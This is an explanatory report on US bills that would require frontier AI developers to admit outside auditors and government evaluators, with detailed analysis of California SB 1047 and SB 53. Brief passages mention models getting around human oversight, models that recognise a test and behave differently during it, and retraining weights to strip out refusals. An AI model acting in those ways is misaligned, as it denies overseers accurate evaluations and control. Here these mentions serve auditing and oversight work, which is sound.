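# US bills requiring AI developers to admit outside auditors and government evaluators

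## What the bills regulate and how to read an access clause

American developers of the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may examine their work, and on what terms. Since 2023, members of Congress and state legislators have proposed laws that would require developers to give independent auditors or government evaluators access to their records, staff or models. California's legislature passed one such bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Illinois enacted the first audit requirement, SB 315, in July 2026. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act was still under revision in December 2026.

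Much of the text in these bills is similar, including the definitions, incident reporting rules and whistleblower protections. The differences that matter most for outside scrutiny are in the access clause, the few lines that specify who gets access and what they can see.

### The models and companies in scope

Most of the bills define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Engineers estimate that figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed the threshold.

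Computing power appeals to legislators because a company knows the number before training starts and a regulator can check it against records of chips and electricity, whereas dangerous abilities can't be measured until the model exists. But computing power is only a proxy for ability. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, includes one remedy. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require a federal official to recommend each year, beginning by January 2028, whether the definitions need updating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting as frontier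 any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition changes with the field, but someone has to judge how far behind each system is.

The heavier duties usually fall only on a large developer, which must also exceed a revenue threshold. Illinois sets this at $500 million in annual gross revenue, according to a summary of the statute by the law firm Cooley. The federal draft adds a second, lower threshold, so a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as a frontier developer at all. The argument for such thresholds is that a yearly audit is a small expense for a company with half a billion dollars in sales but could bankrupt a university laboratory. However, a developer's revenue may not reflect how dangerous its models are. A startup with several billion dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train a model using well over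 10^26 operations and still be exempt from the audit.

### Three kinds of outside scrutiny

The main document for a large developer under these laws is its safety framework, which SB 1047 called a safety and security protocol. In it, the developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning severe harm that the bills define by numbers of deaths or injuries or by property damage. Under the Illinois law, according to Cooley, the developer sets thresholds for this risk, describes its mitigations, and reviews both before releasing a model or putting it to significant internal use. The framework also covers the use of third-party evaluators, the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and the protection of unreleased weights (the file of learned parameters, which lets anyone who holds it run the model). It also addresses the company's own use of its models, including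 the chance that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must publish the framework and comply with it.

Most of these items are headings, and the developer fills them in. That includes deciding how much risk is too much.

It matters a great deal what a bill requires an outsider to check. In a compliance audit, the outsider checks whether the developer followed the law or its own framework. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. In a government evaluation, a public agency or its contractors test the model itself.

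Suppose a company's framework requires the model to take a test of twenty questions about growing dangerous pathogens before each release, and blocks the release only if the model answers all twenty correctly. The model gets nineteen right, the staff record the score and file it on time, and the company releases the model. A compliance auditor would pass the company because it followed its own rule. An auditor judging whether the framework is adequate would fail it, because a model that gets nineteen right is already dangerous and the rule allows its release. Government evaluators might not read the rule at all. They would test the model with their own questions and report what it can do.

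Compliance audits have the advantage that the auditor works from a written text, the company knows in advance what it has to satisfy, and two competent auditors ought to reach the same answer. But they reward vagueness, because a developer that makes strict, specific promises has more ways to fail than one that makes vague promises. An adequacy assessment removes that reward but needs a standard from another source. Brundage and colleagues, whose work comes largely out of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), want auditors to verify the company's claims and also evaluate its practices against its own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice. Best practice may be a weak standard while a handful of companies set it.

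The bills differ on what the auditor must assess. The Illinois compliance audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, how its internal controls work, and where it has materially deviated. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require the same outside body to assess both compliance and adequacy.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator find out

Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products. A law can require more access than that, and four levels are worth distinguishing.

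The first kind of access is to documents and staff. An auditor can use internal records and interviews to learn how a company makes decisions, including whether it ran tests when it claims, who had doubts about a release, and which bad results it left out of the published report. This is enough for most of a compliance audit, even without access to the model. But it is a poor way to find dangers that the company's own testers missed, because the auditor sees only what the testers wrote down.

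Queries to the public model show what an ordinary customer can get from it and whether its safeguards withstand the tricks the evaluator tries. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and separate filters that screen requests and answers. They also make the results hard to interpret, because when the model refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to help or is only blocked by a safeguard that someone else could later get past.

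Evaluators can settle that question by querying the model with its safeguards removed, which measures its underlying ability. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, evaluators also need the record of intermediate steps. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, explained in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made on the way.

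An evaluator with the weights and internals can retrain the model to see how little effort it takes to remove the refusals, which is what a thief would do. The evaluator can also look inside the network for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it, and can confirm that the model under test is the one the company sells. Developers have good reason to be most reluctant to grant this access, because a leak of the weights gives away the product. Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements borrowed from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

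The four kinds of access are not quite cumulative. An evaluator who holds only the weights knows a great deal about the model but almost nothing about who may overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues make this a main reason for auditing whole organisations, since harm can arise even from a model that a company never releases. For a compliance audit, a week in the company's files may be more useful than the weights.

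The same paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader may place in the result. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper sets as the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the fourth level. The paper describes the third and fourth levels as infeasible for now, so no access clause, however broad, can currently provide that degree of certainty.

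### Six questions for every bill

The bills become much easier to compare if one puts the same questions to each.

1. Who must admit outsiders? The thresholds for computing and revenue decide this, and a small change in either can add or drop a company.
2. Who gets in? It may be a firm that the developer picks and pays, a government agency, or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates, on a model that California bills proposed earlier. Payment matters as much as the licence: Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.
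3. To what? A clause may name documents, staff, models or weights, or it may use a general phrase. The Obernolte–Trahan draft has a general phrase, covering unredacted materials and other information "reasonably necessary" for the work, which leaves room for a fight over the weights.
4. Under what secrecy terms? The same draft would let developers impose reasonable security protocols and limits on access to protect trade secrets. A developer that reads "reasonable" broadly could take back much of what the answer to the third question gave.
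5. Who sees the results? The unredacted report, which still contains the trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, may go to the company's board, to a regulator or to both, while the public gets a redacted version or a summary.
6. What does refusal cost? A single fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a developer right at the $500 million line. If each day of refusal counts as a separate violation, as in the federal draft, a year of it could cost $365 million.

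### The voluntary arrangements that the bills would replace

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models before and after release under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private auditors could offer.

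In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money.

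The second, newer arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The order sets no threshold for computing power or revenue. Cyber capability is a closer measure of the danger than a count of computing operations, but a developer cannot determine on its own whether a model is covered and has to ask. The order also bars reading these provisions as authority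 for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. Companies at a White House meeting on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings, so it deserves some caution. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with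 detailed logs of who had access. The White House had still not published the text by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described how much remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

The framework is entirely voluntary in law. A contributor to Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have imposed preclearance without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress. In practice, the administration put heavy pressure on two companies within weeks of the order. It restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step that the Brennan Center (2026) described as a ban on use by foreigners and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) as the end of public access. Then OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government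 had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *What Should Be Done* treats both episodes as proof that the order created a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion about the framework. The episodes are good evidence that officials can press a developer without any statute, but weaker evidence about how the August framework works, because both came before it.

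Private evaluators have less leverage still. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers give them non-public access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but that commitment is also voluntary. On the day of the June order, OpenAI proposed mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* saw the proposal as reflecting both real concern about safety and commercial interest, since mandatory reviews would favour large,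 well-funded companies.

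## California SB 1047: annual audits, passed and vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters caused by the largest AI models. Its requirements included yearly audits, cybersecurity, safety testing, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Illinois reused much of the audit clause's language in its 2026 law.

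### The models and developers in scope

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model", its name for a frontier model, as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations that cost more than $100 million. Developers were to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average cloud prices when training began. The bill also applied to any company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

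The bill covered a model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so the price of computing mattered as much as the amount. Spending $100 million on 10^26 operations works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. If cloud prices fell to half that, a developer could use nearly twice the threshold amount of computing without being covered. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could revise the operation counts every year, but not the dollar figures, which rose only with inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure if training at 10^26 operations became cheaper than $100 million and such models turned out to be dangerous. The most advanced models at the time used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount of computing, so the bill was aimed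 at the next generation.

SB 1047 had no revenue test, so even a startup with hardly any sales would have needed an audit once it trained a large enough model.

The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. The bill did not specify a number for "mass casualties".

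### What the auditor would check and see

From January 1, 2026, every developer of a covered model would have had to retain a third-party auditor each year. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid the fee, since the bill provided no other funding. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 1, 2027 to issue binding rules protecting the integrity and independence of audits, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them first. For the first year, auditors would have had only an instruction to follow "best practices for auditors", which gave them little guidance because the field had so few established practices.

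The auditor would have assessed compliance with the bill's main safety section, which contained more than procedures. It prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required reasonable care in the choice of safeguards. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, an auditor would have had to judge the safeguards themselves. For the imaginary company from the previous section, that would have meant considering whether a sensible developer would block a release only when the model answers all twenty pathogen questions correctly.

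The compliance audit therefore included an assessment of adequacy, but the standard for that assessment was loose. The bill listed several considerations, none of them conclusive, for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They included the quality of the developer's safety framework, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

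Two other provisions would have made the auditor's work easier. The framework would have had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which would have somewhat reduced the incentive to make vague promises. Before release, the developer would also have had to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure.

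The access clause is a single sentence entitling the auditor to "unredacted materials as necessary" for the work, which clearly covers documents. It doesn't mention staff, although the auditor had to report on whether the senior people in charge of compliance had real authority, and that is hard to learn without talking to anyone. Whether "materials" includes a model or its weights is debatable. A developer could argue that a compliance audit needs only the test records, and the auditor could reply that nobody can vouch for a model's risk from the company's own records. The bill did not say who should settle such a dispute, though the agency's rules might have. It also set no confidentiality terms for the auditor, so the auditor's contract with the developer would have set them.

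The bill required the audit report to assess in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, identify any violations, with recommendations for better compliance, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor had to sign the report and certify the results. The developer had to undergo the audit but did not have to follow the recommendations.

### The Attorney General's right to the unredacted report

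The bill required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the same copy to the state Attorney General. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that state or federal law keeps confidential. It had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model remained available, plus five years.

The Attorney General could obtain the unredacted report on request, without a court order or any suspicion of wrongdoing. The bill exempted the Attorney General's copy from California's public records law so that competitors and journalists could not obtain it.

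An earlier, more demanding version of the bill would have required developers to send their full safety frameworks and audit reports to a specialist state body, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations. Under the final text, no official would hold the full report unless the Attorney General requested it. This has a security advantage, because a state office that stores every leading developer's secrets is an attractive target for thieves. The Attorney General's power to request the full report would also discourage excessive redaction, since developers would know that someone could compare the redacted and full versions.

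The weakness is that the Attorney General's office would have done the comparing, and few of its lawyers could tell whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. The agency that wrote the audit rules could have used the full reports to find out where audits were going wrong, but the bill gave it no right to see them. A redacted page also tells a reader little about whether the hidden passage is worth requesting.

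Calvin expected auditors to help keep developers honest about redactions. That is plausible for the safety framework, which the auditor would see in full. It is less plausible for the audit report, because the developer would redact it after the auditor had signed it. The next year's auditor could check those redactions, but by then the public would have had only the redacted version for a year.

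### Penalties for developers and auditors

The large fines applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could sue the developer for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost just over $100 million in computing, the maximum would be about $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

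Failing to hire an auditor doesn't normally injure anyone, so a developer that skipped the audit would usually have faced no fine. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* likewise interprets the text as allowing fines, with a few exceptions, only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction ordering the developer to admit an auditor, but refusing would usually have had serious consequences only after a judge issued the order.

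After a disaster, an audit report that listed ignored safeguards, or the absence of any report, would also have been useful evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care. That would have given a prudent company a reason to commission a proper audit even without the threat of a fine.

Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could have been fined even if no harm resulted. The maximum fine would have been $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. A firm that did a reckless audit could therefore have paid more than a developer that had no audit done.

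These provisions were carelessly drafted. The penalty meant for auditors who misrepresent their findings refers to the wrong paragraph, the one on the developer's duty to publish. The $50,000 limit mentions only the section on operators of large computing clusters. The instruction to follow the agency's audit rules points to the subdivision on computing thresholds. A court would probably have seen what the legislature intended, and the broader wording about intentional violations would have covered an auditor who lied anyway, but a defence lawyer could still have exploited these errors.

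### How an optional audit became a yearly duty

The bill that the Senate sent to the Assembly required developers to conduct audits, but to bring in third parties only "as appropriate". Its main institution was a new Frontier Model Division. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the Division would be part of the state's technology department and would review the compliance certificates that developers submitted each year. It would also run an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. The Senate passed this version on May 21, 2024, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The vote was 32 to 1.

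In June, the Assembly's privacy committee made the audit compulsory. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor to use or release a covered model. The committee also moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one member each from the open-source community, industry and academia, and two appointed by the legislature. It wanted the board to supervise the Division because the Division would now decide both which developers the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript published by CalMatters.

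In its strongest form, SB 1047's audit duty would have barred a company from selling its model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The committee insisted that the bill did not create a state licensing regime. No official would have approved models, but the requirement was still fairly close to a licence.

In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only after substantial changes. It wanted the bill to drop the Division and the state's power to enforce standards for the content of safety frameworks before any harm had occurred. The company argued that best practices in AI safety were still a research question and that the state might well require the wrong things. It proposed making companies publish a framework, punishing them for lying about it, and holding them liable if a poor framework contributed to a catastrophe.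 The letter did not mention audits, although someone would have to look inside a company to find out whether it was lying.

Wiener's amendments of August 15 gave Anthropic part of what it wanted. They dropped the Division and gave the Government Operations Agency what Calvin called the Division's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The Board remained and grew to nine members, adding expertise in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The amendments also removed fines for violations that had caused no harm or imminent risk, which eliminated the financial penalty for skipping an audit. They were stricter on auditors, adding a penalty for misrepresentation and making the rules auditors had to follow binding, where the Division would have issued only guidance.

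An opponent writing in From the New World called these changes a deception and claimed that the Division had just been renamed the Board. That was wrong, because the June text includes both bodies, with one supervising the other. The writer's point about power was stronger, since the state kept its authority to regulate auditors and the Board had to approve every rule.

The version of the bill that reached the governor required an annual report instead of a certificate before release, so developers could have released a model without waiting for an audit. It also moved the start date for audits up from 2028 to 2026. This change seems to have come late. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still gave the date as 2028 on August 19, and the Assembly amended the bill again on August 22, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill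 1047*.

### Supporters, opponents and the final votes

The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Service Employees International Union's California council and several AI safety groups supported it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it.

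The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, as did many other business groups, including the state's land title insurers and fuel retailers. The national U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would hinder innovation and investment. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta raised concerns with Wiener and that OpenAI wanted regulation to come from the federal government. Some opposition came from Wiener's own party. Representative Nancy Pelosi urged a veto, according to Fortune (2024), and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the August amendments in a letter but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic construction.

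The debate over the bill was mostly about issues other than audits. In the statements that the Assembly's privacy committee quoted in June, the California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague duties, harsh penalties and liability for other people's misuse of a model, and Chamber of Progress feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. Neither group mentioned auditors. The sponsors, quoted in the same document, spoke of guardrails and safeguards in general terms.

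The most detailed comment on the audit clause came from Anthropic, which would have had to comply with it. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It worried that the state might use audits to regain the control it had just given up. The agency's safety guidance was not binding, but its rules for auditors were, and auditors had to measure compliance with the whole safety section, including the duty of reasonable care. An agency with strong views about the right safeguards could therefore write those views into the audit rules. Anthropic did not expect this to lead to unnecessary enforcement, but found the wording ambiguous enough to raise concerns.

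That is a fair reading of the text, but the power had limits. The bill directed the agency to regulate the auditing process, and rules on what counts as a safe model would have been hard to justify under that mandate. Anthropic was open to outside auditors in principle. In the same letter, it named them as one way to keep regulation adaptable and complained that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether companies followed their own safety plans. The company thought the clause could produce clear standards and a working market for audits if the state implemented it well, but that auditors might spend their time on matters far from the core safety questions if the state implemented it badly.

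The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and FastDemocracy lists another 15 members as not voting. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, 30 to 9. Only one senator had voted no in May, so opposition in the Senate had grown despite amendments meant to calm critics.

### Newsom's veto and the sponsors' reply

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he does not mention audits or auditors (Newsom 2024). He names the Board of Frontier Models once, when describing what the bill would do, and does not criticise the board.

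His main objection was to the threshold. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

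The first objection has some force. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold as the evidence changed, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded a dangerous model that was cheap to train. The second is weaker because the obligations fell on the company that trained the model and on operators of large computing clusters. A business that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties. A developer can also test at the training stage whether a model is able to help with weapons, however its customers later use it.

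Neither objection depends on the audit clause. Without it, the threshold would have been just as crude, and the bill would still not have accounted for how people use a model. A bad threshold applies every duty in the bill to the wrong companies, not just the audit requirement. Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences, which suggests that he did not oppose checks on developers. He had heard from Google, Meta and OpenAI and may have had reasons that he left out of his public veto message, but on the published evidence, the audit clause did not cause the veto.

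In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which his office released the same day, Wiener said the veto message contradicted itself by faulting the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", given the researchers who had helped to shape it, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change it. Newsom's two criticisms can both be true, because a badly chosen threshold can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless large ones. Wiener's complaint about timing is harder to dismiss, because the legislature had spent months amending the bill and the cost threshold had been in the text since at least early June.

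Wiener argued more broadly that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left the companies under no binding restrictions. Calvin called the decision a dangerous gamble with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a wealthy industry. None of them defended the audit clause, which Newsom had not criticized.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The company had been less critical in August 2024, when it told Newsom that SB 1047 would let each developer decide the details of its safety framework. SB 1047 did mandate some specific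 measures, such as the ability to shut a model down. But under the final version, the state agency could write binding rules only on the computing thresholds and the audit.

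## California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan HB 4668: audit clauses proposed in 2025

In 2025, legislators in California, New York and Michigan proposed audit clauses for frontier developers. In July, a California Assembly committee added one to SB 53, Scott Wiener's successor to the vetoed SB 1047. The clause stayed in the bill for about six weeks.

### What the California working group recommended

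The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto published their final report on June 17, 2025. Their leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group endorsed no particular bill but argued for outside scrutiny. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, quotes that argument at length.

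The group argued that transparency is limited because a developer can disclose only what it knows. It doubted that developers alone could fully understand the risks of a technology that was spreading so quickly. Outside evaluators would help because there are thousands of them, their varied backgrounds let them notice what a company's staff overlook, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The group also cited tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about lung cancer, and energy companies, whose internal simulations had predicted serious harm. It thought independent evidence could have helped policymakers make better decisions about energy and limited the damage.

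It also argued that verification would benefit developers. A company could prove that it followed best practice, which might reduce its legal exposure, and a competitor that cut corners would stand out.

Much of this supports having many people test the model, rather than a compliance audit. Thousands of testers with different backgrounds can find dangers that nobody expected by trying out the model. A single firm that reads a company's files to check whether it kept its promises has neither as many people nor as wide a range of backgrounds. The group also distinguished third parties from the "second-party contractors" that developers hire to test their models, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays closely resembles a second party. The committee presented its audit clause as carrying out the group's recommendation, but the clause covered only a small part of it.

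### The clause of July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. By July 8 the bill required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, termed a "safety and security protocol", but it still did not require an audit. At the July 16 hearing, Wiener accepted an audit requirement from the privacy committee, which then approved the bill unanimously. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that technology companies had renewed their objections.

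From January 1, 2030, a large developer would have had to retain an independent auditor at least once a year. At this stage a large developer was a company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had annual revenue above $100 million. The auditor would have answered two questions:

1. Had the developer substantially complied with its own framework over the past year, and where had it not?
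2. Were there parts of the framework too unclear for anyone to tell whether the developer had complied?

This was only a compliance audit and did not include SB 1047's test of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The hypothetical company whose model answered nineteen of the twenty pathogen questions would have passed. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, acknowledged this at the hearing, saying that developers would define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them.

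The second question was still an improvement, because vague promises make a compliance audit easier to pass, and the auditor would have had to list them. The bill also required the framework to describe its contents "in specific detail", so the list could have served as evidence that the developer had broken the law.

The access clause was broader than SB 1047's. It covered everything the developer had produced to comply with the act and "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That would have included test results and the reasoning behind release decisions, since the developer had to publish both, with redactions, for each model. The clause didn't mention interviews with staff. An auditor who wanted to query the model could have argued that it was reasonably necessary material, but that would have been difficult because an auditor can usually learn from records whether a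 company ran its tests. The audit team had to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of these models.

Few people would have seen the audit results. The developer would have kept the full report for five years, and the auditor would have sent the Attorney General a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The summary would have been exempt from the public records law, although the Attorney General could have shared it with the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. The public would have received only an annual report that combined findings from all the developers without naming any of them. By contrast, SB 1047 required each developer to publish a redacted copy of its audit.

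The clause also gave the Attorney General no express right to the full report. Another part of the bill partly made up for this. It barred developers from using contracts, including nondisclosure agreements, to stop an outside firm that assessed catastrophic risk, or the firm's employees, from going to the Attorney General. The firm needed reasonable cause to believe that its information showed a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act.

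The fines depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it created:

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million the first time, then $10 million |
| Any violation by an auditor | $10,000 |

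Under SB 53, a developer that refused to hire an auditor would usually have faced a maximum fine of $100,000, because it would have knowingly broken the law but the refusal alone would rarely have put anyone's life at risk. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $100 million threshold, and possibly less than the audit would have cost. It was still more than under SB 1047, which in most cases set no fine for skipping an audit. But the maximum fine for a dishonest auditor was lower under SB 53, at $10,000, a fifth of the figure in SB 1047.

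### Who removed the clause

SB 53 lost its audit clause at the end of August 2025. The Assembly's appropriations committee set the bill aside on August 20 and approved it with amendments on Friday, August 29, by 11 votes to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published the following week, reported that the previous Friday's amendments had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A second round of amendments on September 5 weakened other parts of the bill.

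In a second analysis, dated September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits first among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not say whose concerns they were.

According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, the appropriations committee decides in secret which of these bills go forward, and nobody in the Capitol claimed responsibility for the edits. Wiener said in an interview on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details. His staff said they could not answer questions about why the amendments were made or who had been involved in individual edits. His communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added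 that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that Wiener had talked with TechNet.

The public record does not identify who asked for the removal of the audit clause. In a letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations, including TechNet, had opposed the July 8 version of SB 53 unless Wiener amended it. They wanted him to drop the new transparency reports and let developers rely on the model cards they already published, which would need only a high-level summary of evaluations and of "the involvement of third-party assessments, if any". The final law kept the reports, but it lets a model card serve as one, and its wording on outside evaluators is very close to what the coalition requested. The coalition is therefore a plausible source for the general direction of the changes, but its letter isn't evidence about the audit clause itself, because the July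 8 version didn't yet contain one.

On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, instead urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had such an agreement with CAISI, so it could presumably have avoided a state audit even with the audit clause in place.

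Cost to the state is a less likely explanation, even though the clause was removed in the committee that reviews spending. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the Attorney General's office would have had to read only a few summaries a year.

Bauer-Kahan explained at the start of the September 11 hearing that the Assembly had sent the bill back to the privacy committee because of the floor amendments (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The committee had one more chance to restore the audits, but it approved the bill without them, 12 to 1. The session was nearly over, and another amendment could have put the whole bill at risk. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 the next day, the Senate agreed on September 13, and Newsom signed it on September 29.

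### What SB 53 requires instead of an audit

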